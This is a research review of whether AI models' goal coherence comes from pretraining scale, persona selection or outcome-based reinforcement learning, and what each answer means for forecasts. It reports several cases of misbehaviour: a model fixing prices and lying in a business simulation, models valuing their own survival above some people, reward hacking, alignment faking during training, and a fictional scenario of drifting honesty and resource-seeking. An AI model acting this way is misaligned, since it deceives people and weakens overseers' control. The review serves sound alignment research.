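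Reinforcement learning seems to favour solutions that the base model could already produce. Yue and colleagues measured how probable the base model found the trained model's solutions to two competition problems, with 16 solutions from each model. The trained model's solutions were among those the base model was most likely to write. Two problems are a small sample, but a larger comparison supports the same conclusion. The competition problems that the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve. The training seems to add weight to some of the solution methods learned in pretraining, roughly as persona selection does with characters.

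The choice of algorithm made little difference. For six algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy was about 43 to 44 points below the base model's pass@256 on unseen problems from the same source. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't preserve variety, since it left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned methods the base model lacked.

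Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical replies, so some of the trained models' gain on one attempt may come from learning how to present an answer. This handicap makes the base models' lead at high k more impressive. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the lead. When the researchers read the solutions to 25 very hard school maths problems that each model had answered correctly at least once, they found sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's.

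Researchers dispute whether the result holds for other training methods. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that the right order of training problems can take a model beyond its base version. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would do so, and their models come from runs that are short by the standards of large companies. The dispute also matters for coherence, because if this training only reweights what pretraining taught, it can do little to build a new kind of goal pursuit.

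### Staying in character before and after

Yue and colleagues measured only success at tasks, while Oh and colleagues also tested how models perform when playing characters. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they call the base model although it has already had instruction tuning, and trained copies of it on GSM8K. They then had each copy solve problems from MATH500, a harder set, while acting as one of 16 characters, including experts and people in various jobs. Stability is the accuracy under the worst character divided by the accuracy under the best. The last column is a score for staying in character on PersonaGym, a separate role-playing test.

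| Training | Mean accuracy | Worst character | Best character | Stability | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Instruction tuning on worked solutions | 34.6% | 30.3% | 37.2% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| Outcome-based RL | 46.8% | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| Outcome-based RL with random characters in the prompts | 47.1% | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

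According to the paper's abstract, outcome-based reinforcement learning systematically makes models less sensitive to the character in the prompt, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Stability across characters rose only from 0.619 to 0.675 on MATH500, hardly changed on GSM8K (0.956 to 0.959), and fell slightly on easy programming problems (0.741 to 0.721). Instruction tuning raised stability much more, mostly by lowering the best score. Two copies of the model trained on answers from larger models were also more stable than the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

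The claim rests partly on a comparison of released models, in which the Qwen3 family was more stable than Llama 3 and Gemma 3. But only the largest Qwen3 model in that comparison was trained directly with reinforcement learning. The smaller ones were distilled from larger Qwen3 models, and the three families differ in many other ways.

Stability can also rise just because accuracy does. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time as one character and 60% of the time as another, which gives a stability of 0.50. With F equal to 27, the formula predicts success rates of 92% and 98% after training, which give a stability of 0.94. But the better character's odds of success are still 3.5 times the other's, as they were before training. In the MATH500 results, the odds of success under the best character were 2.1 times those under the worst before training and 1.9 times after ordinary outcome-based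 training, so ordinary training did little to make the assigned character matter less. With random characters in the training prompts, the ratio fell to 1.4.

The small fall in the role-playing score, from 3.19 to 3.06, could mean that a stronger assistant persona resists other characters, or equally that the model has settled into one way of writing out mathematics. Instruction tuning on the same problems caused a much larger change. Both reinforcement learning runs used the same reward, yet role-playing got worse in one and better in the other, so the content of the training prompts at least partly determines how well the model takes on characters. This makes it hard to predict the effect on the assistant persona from the reward alone.

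The earlier evidence from Olmo models is mixed. Reinforcement learning changed the smaller Olmo 3's ranking of values less than the other training stages did, which suggests that the model's character mostly survived. But it determined most of Olmo 2's pattern of sycophancy, and it erased the larger Olmo 3's gain in chat quality from preference tuning. Chat quality is a poor measure of character, but the drop suggests that reinforcement learning can undo some of what preference tuning adds.

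None of these comparisons tests whether a model's preferences form cycles, or whether it describes itself the same way every time. Such a test could use the publicly released models that Yue and colleagues studied, which started as Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and then had the same kind of outcome-based training on GSM8K and another maths set. Together with the original base models, they allow a comparison at three sizes, with and without this training, and with no instruction tuning in between. If choices between outcomes became more coherent after training on maths alone, the cause could be better reasoning or a shift towards one character. Repeating the test with a fixed character in the prompt would help to separate the two. If the choices didn't become more coherent, the coherence of commercial assistants would more likely come from other stages of post-training,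 though such small runs couldn't rule out an effect from much heavier training.

### Agency outside the persona

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed systems that have no persona. Networks that started from random parameters have learned to play chess, shogi and Go better than any human, without seeing human games. Marks and colleagues raise this example as an objection to their own account, then give two reasons why language models may be different.

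Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that a model already has. The results of Yue and colleagues support this for mathematics. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, but they also cite one in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

The other reason is that adapting a persona is easier than building goal pursuit from nothing. To predict text about people, a model has to simulate agents with many different goals, and training can reuse this ability. Marks and colleagues compare this to how evolution adapted the vertebrate forelimb for different uses without producing a new limb each time. Nearly all post-training takes the form of a conversation between a user and an assistant and rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show. The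 argument would weaken if developers rewarded success at tasks that no character in the pretraining data performs, such as interpreting data from industrial sensors or directly running hundreds of factories.

Marks and colleagues leave open how far models will "remain persona-like" as reinforcement learning grows, and how anyone would notice agency that doesn't come from a persona. A commenter on the online version of the paper calls this question especially important and answers it with the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional forecast published in 2025. In it, developers eventually use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and the model changes in stages.

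The pretrained model can simulate any author. Training it as an assistant fixes one identity, a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot, which heavy training on agent tasks then gradually distorts. The meaning of "honest" narrows so that it interferes with tasks less often, and the model comes to treat lying as acceptable when a task requires it. The model also learns to gather information, accumulate resources and flatter people because these help with many tasks. At first it does this to be a better assistant. But working through that justification every time takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, and the model ends up pursuing these things for their own sake. With further training, the original identity becomes unrecognisable.

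Someone asked in reply whether these goals would belong to the assistant or the underlying model. The commenter answered that they would be the assistant's, though by that point the distinction would be breaking down. Using the forelimb comparison, the two agreed that something descended from the assistant persona would remain, but that it would look less and less like any character in the pretraining data. This differs from the "shoggoth" view, in which the model has its own goals behind the mask. The system in this scenario could be highly coherent, but knowing the persona it came from would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

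*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) is more sceptical of persona theory. It accepts that training can select for human concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless" fairly easily, but calls the theory an incomplete account of how AI behaves now and will behave in future. It considers Anthropic's apparent reliance on the theory risky.

The case that the persona survives heavy training rests mostly on experience. Post-training grew considerably during 2025, and Marks and colleagues have the intuition, which they did not measure, that their account did not seem to become a worse guide to AI assistants over that year. Their coin-flip experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the outcome it preferred while writing the user's turn, can't settle the question because it compares a base model with a model that has had every kind of post-training.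 The same is true of the observation that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when it received the beginning of a document on making anthrax with no chat format. Training to refuse dangerous requests explains this more naturally than rewards for correct answers do.

The exact wording of a prompt affects the quality of a model's answer much less than it used to, and people disagree about what this shows. In an online exchange about personas, one side takes it as a sign that reinforcement learning has moved models away from the text they learned to predict. The other side replies that models now respond to requests much as a person would, as one would expect if training had strengthened a human-like persona. Reliable success at tasks would produce the same trend, since a model that can solve a problem should solve it however the user phrases it.

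An example from Marks and colleagues could be turned into a better test. In a simulation, developers told Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business and maximise its profits, and it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The model may have been playing a ruthless businessperson, a character common in pretraining text, or outcome-based training may have left it with a habit of pursuing whatever the task scores. Researchers could repeat the simulation with prompts that assign scrupulous characters, using versions of one model saved before and after the outcome-based training. If the characters trade honestly in both versions, the persona determines the behaviour. If they do so only in the earlier version, the training has either weakened the model's ability to stay in character or added a drive that overrides the character. Role-playing tasks with no score to maximise would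 help to tell these apart, because a model that had merely become worse at role-play should do badly on those too.

The model's written reasoning might also provide evidence. Outcome-based training shapes it heavily by reinforcing whatever reasoning came before a correct answer. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether a model treats this reasoning as the assistant's own thoughts or as a computation that helps produce the assistant's reply. If the model treats it as the assistant's thoughts, they expect it to stay readable and in character. If the model treats it as a computation, training could change the reasoning a great deal while the assistant's replies still sounded the same.

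## What each answer implies for forecasts

Forecasting how coherent later models will be requires choosing whether to extend the trend in pretraining or in post-training. While developers scaled up pretraining and kept post-training small, the choice made little difference because newer models nearly always had more of both. Since late 2024, the two have grown at very different rates, so each explanation of coherence now leads to a different forecast.

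### How developers divide training compute

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining, when OpenAI increased its pretraining compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. OpenAI increased it another tenfold for GPT-4.5 but quietly retired that model. Companies turned instead to training existing pretrained models with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

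In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than its predecessor. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's example, a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train can be matched by one that costs $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Post-training's share of the cost rises from 1% to 9%, although the developer spends no more on it.

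Epoch also cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of the pretraining budget would match it in eight months. Epoch therefore expected such growth to last not much more than a year, and total training compute to rise again afterward. It predicted that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 on more compute than it used for GPT-4.5.

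SemiAnalysis' industry report *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, so that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. If this is right, these models are a natural experiment in which pretraining stayed constant while reinforcement learning increased. Any rise in preference coherence from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would have to come from post-training.

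Some direct measurements come from outside the largest companies. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counted about 1.4 million GPU hours of reinforcement learning in one full training pipeline, or 17% of the total excluding offline data generation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that when a fixed budget is split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% in a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% in one with 680 million. A straight line through those two points, with parameters on a logarithmic scale, reaches half at around 900 billion parameters, but the experiment gives no reason to trust a line extended that far.

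The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes pretraining as "highly" compute-intensive and post-training as "moderately" so. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model, and claims that the same is now true at the leading AI companies. This company blog is a second-hand source on Cursor, and one coding model is weak support for the broader claim.

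Reinforcement learning's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in GPU hours or calculations. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5% to 20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning takes twice as many GPU hours for the same number of calculations. The 17% of GPU hours above would be about 9% of the calculations if everything else ran at the speed of pretraining.

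The invented models below show how much depends on the explanation.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Outcome-based RL compute | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 101 | 40 | 200 |
| Share spent on outcome-based RL | 1% | 25% | 50% |

The step from A to B resembles the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. If pretraining scale produces coherence, B should be less coherent than A, and C should be about as coherent as A. If outcome-based reinforcement learning produces it, coherence should rise from A to B and again from B to C. If persona selection produces it, the table isn't enough to make a forecast, because it doesn't describe the post-training examples.

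### If pretraining scale is the source

If coherence comes from pretraining scale, forecasters would extrapolate the parameters, data and compute of pretraining and assume an unchanged post-training recipe. Distillation complicates this because, as Epoch points out, a larger model may write training data for a smaller one. Epoch asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger model's. If GPT-5 learned from a larger model's text, the size of its own pretraining run would understate the scale of training that produced it.

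Mazeika and colleagues hold that value systems have already emerged in AI models, whether or not developers want them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48*, which presents their work as the center's own, says the findings challenge the view that a model's answers merely reflect biases in its training data. It highlights that some models valued their own continued existence above the well-being of certain people. It also warns that more advanced models may pursue goals more strongly if preferences become more structured with scale. On this reading, values that nobody chose become firmer as models get larger.

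The hopeful reply is that these values come from human text, so they should be recognisably human, and developers can change the text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether changing the text changes a model's behaviour by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only the material about AI systems. According to Marks and colleagues, more descriptions of badly behaved AIs made the finished assistant behave worse, and more descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. This is encouraging for developers who control the text, but less so for those who train on the internet as it is, where many of the stories about AI are about machines turning on people.

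Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is hopeful about pretraining for a different reason. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he says he has lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from scaling up pretraining alone from 5–10% in early 2024 to 1–5%. He argues that training a model only to predict should produce a predictor rather than an agent, and that this has stayed true through a great deal of scaling.

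Hubinger and Mazeika et al. could both be right, because a model can rank 500 outcomes consistently when asked to choose and still do nothing to bring any of them about. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences didn't predict their behaviour on real tasks, which is consistent with this. The worried forecast therefore needs evidence that preference coherence rises with scale and that it carries over into action as models grow.

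### If persona selection is the source

If coherence comes from post-training, compute would be a poor predictor of it. Better predictors would be how completely the post-training data specify one character and how strongly the model keeps to that character when the setting changes. Both depend on decisions that developers have yet to make, so past trends would be less useful for predicting the next model than its training recipe.

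On the hopeful reading, developers can write the character they want. In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) described how the assistant began as a barely specified character, and how models then filled in the gaps, partly from what people wrote about earlier chatbots. Replying to readers, nostalgebraist called the problem neglected and added that for all anyone knows "it could even be easy!" nostalgebraist proposes writing a full character and making training on it the main stage of post-training, without a separate push for helpfulness. Refusals would then follow from the character, and a user could predict them as one predicts what a friend would refuse to do. At present, nostalgebraist complains, the answer may depend on which version of the character appears in a given run.

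One reader suggested an experiment to test whether a badly written character causes incoherence. Developers would train a model to answer as Abraham Lincoln, using another model to judge which answers best fit everything Lincoln wrote. Because Lincoln was a real person, we already know his character was reasonably coherent. If a model trained to play an invented character had problems that the Lincoln model lacked, the likely cause would be how the invented character was written.

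Marks and colleagues add that dangerous behaviour from a persona should have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Pretraining text contains many examples of these traits, so researchers can find out how a network represents them and watch for them in the assistant. If only the persona pursued goals, making an AI system safe would only require giving that one character good intentions.

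One worry is that the chosen character may be shallow. Lu and colleagues found that the persona drifts in some kinds of conversation, and Trhlik and colleagues found that models trade outcomes off differently in a school essay than in a video script. A coherence score from one setting may therefore be a poor predictor of coherence in another.

The character may also hide misalignment. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to a podcast with Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiments, Evans tested three ways of repairing a misaligned model: diluting the bad data with good, correcting the model with further training, and adding prompts that gave an innocent explanation for the bad behaviour. All three may hide the misalignment without removing it, so a repaired model might pass a consistency test and still behave badly in situations the test doesn't cover.

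janus, whose essay *Simulators* anticipated the persona account, described in a comment on *the void* how this might come about. Sydney was the erratic persona of Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, and later models read a lot about it in pretraining. Suppose that a new model sometimes acts like Sydney, and its developers penalise every mention of the name. The model probably still knows about Sydney but has learned to pretend otherwise, and the habit of pretending may spread. janus would prefer to train the model to acknowledge Sydney's influence and explain why it behaves differently.

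Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that the model is simulating a whole story with the assistant in it, and that the story ends badly. The assistant could be sincerely good at first and corrupted later, as in the television series *Breaking Bad*. Even a thorough check of its character would not catch this, and although its stated values would be coherent at every point, a forecast based on them would be wrong.

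How long any of this lasts depends on how far post-training can override pretraining. Hubinger commented that he basically agreed with nostalgebraist, except on the idea that writing about misaligned AI makes misalignment much more likely. He suggested that more such text might shift the relative weight of a good and a bad persona by a couple of bits, while post-training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure. Two bits is a factor of four in the odds. If persona selection follows Bayes' rule, two training examples that are each twice as likely to come from the good persona would cancel that shift. Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, replied that real training may be far from Bayesian, and that Hubinger's point at best halves the worry. *Alignment Pretraining* also provides evidence against Hubinger's view, because it found that the effect of the text survived post-training, though companies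 may post-train their models much more heavily.

### If outcome-based reinforcement learning is the source

Coherence would then grow with the amount of training on outcomes, and that training's share of total compute is a convenient proxy for the amount. But the kind of task probably matters too. Using half of a model's compute on school mathematics problems that take at most a few minutes each might do far less to make it pursue goals over time than a smaller amount of training on running a business for a simulated year. A forecaster would want to know the length of the tasks as well as the compute.

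In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from selecting misaligned personas at 10–15%, and from heavy training on long real-world tasks at 20–25%. He still considers long tasks the most concerning threat. Companies have a strong incentive to train models for jobs such as chief executive, which reward gathering resources and influence. Doing these jobs well requires a coherent agent with long-term goals, so enough training would create one instead of drawing out a character from pretraining. He argues that most such agents would pretend to share their developers' values during training in order to keep their own goals. Once a model pretends well enough, its rewards no longer push its goals in any direction.

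The step about pretending is the weakest. It may hold for most of the agents one could imagine, but training starts from a model of human text and an assistant that has already learned to accept correction, rather than from a random agent. An agent trained from that assistant might continue to accept correction. Whether it would is close to the question of whether the persona survives heavy reinforcement learning.

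Hubinger also thinks that reinforcement learning will select different personas in more capable models. A model might play an AI out of science fiction or its own best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and either could be good or bad. Reinforcement learning favours the science-fiction character in weak models because they play a superintelligence badly, but it rewards strong models for playing one well. A bad superintelligence would be much better at hiding than the blackmailing AIs that researchers have caught so far. In this argument, pretraining scale determines which characters are available and reinforcement learning picks one, so the two interact in a way that could not be predicted from either trend alone.

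The hopeful reading is that reinforcement learning has so far mostly drawn out existing characters. In November 2025, Hubinger thought this was still largely true and that most current models were "pretty well aligned". Evans guesses that most sophisticated agency in today's models comes from personas rather than a hidden alien agent. However, he thinks that reward hacking, where a model exploits a task's scoring without doing what the task was for, may be a drive that isn't part of the assistant persona. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, warns in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* against reading too much into this. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

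How fast the trend could go is also disputed. Ord regards reinforcement learning as an extremely inefficient use of compute, which would mean that improving coherence this way takes a lot of it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, and that it has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, a forecast based on compute alone would be too low.

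People's outlooks don't follow neatly from whether they credit pretraining or post-training for coherence. Hubinger is relaxed about pretraining and alarmed by reinforcement learning. Sam Marks, the lead author of the persona account, commented on *the void* that he doubted describing a good future for AI would help much, because developers will probably reward some bad behaviour by mistake whatever the text says. nostalgebraist, who wrote *the void*, ended it gloomily but still found the problem hopeful.

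### If much of the gain is a measurement effect

Some of the apparent gain in coherence may come from models learning the answer format and knowing more correct answers. Those gains stop once a model has mastered the format and the facts, so extrapolating the whole trend would overestimate future coherence. Forecasters should extrapolate only the gain that remains when researchers score every model the same way on questions with no correct answer.

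Hägele and colleagues are the best-known proponents of a hopeful view, that AIs will become only slightly more coherent in pursuing goals. They expect future AIs to cause industrial accidents, but to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Random failures are also easier to fix, because errors that differ between attempts tend to cancel out. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at the same problem reduced error-incoherence. This works for a repeatable calculation, but hardly for an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a company's records.

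The pessimistic forecast doesn't require models to have coherent goals. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of today's bad behaviour to something like subconscious drives and motivated reasoning rather than deliberate sabotage. It suggests the main cause is poor rewards on tasks that are hard to check. The problem would still eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it, and character training hasn't overcome it in practice. Hägele and colleagues are closer to the pessimistic view than their conclusion suggests, since they too think their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

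Error-incoherence is also the wrong quantity to extrapolate when forecasting harm, because such a forecast needs the number of consistent failures and the damage each one can do, and error-incoherence measures neither. Suppose a model fails at 10% of its tasks and half of those failures are one-off slips, which leaves consistent failures on 5% of tasks. Its successor fails at 2%, and 80% of those failures are slips, which leaves 0.4%. Error-incoherence has risen from roughly 50% to 80%, while consistent failures have become about twelve times rarer. But if people give the successor a hundred times as many tasks, they will see eight times as many consistent failures.
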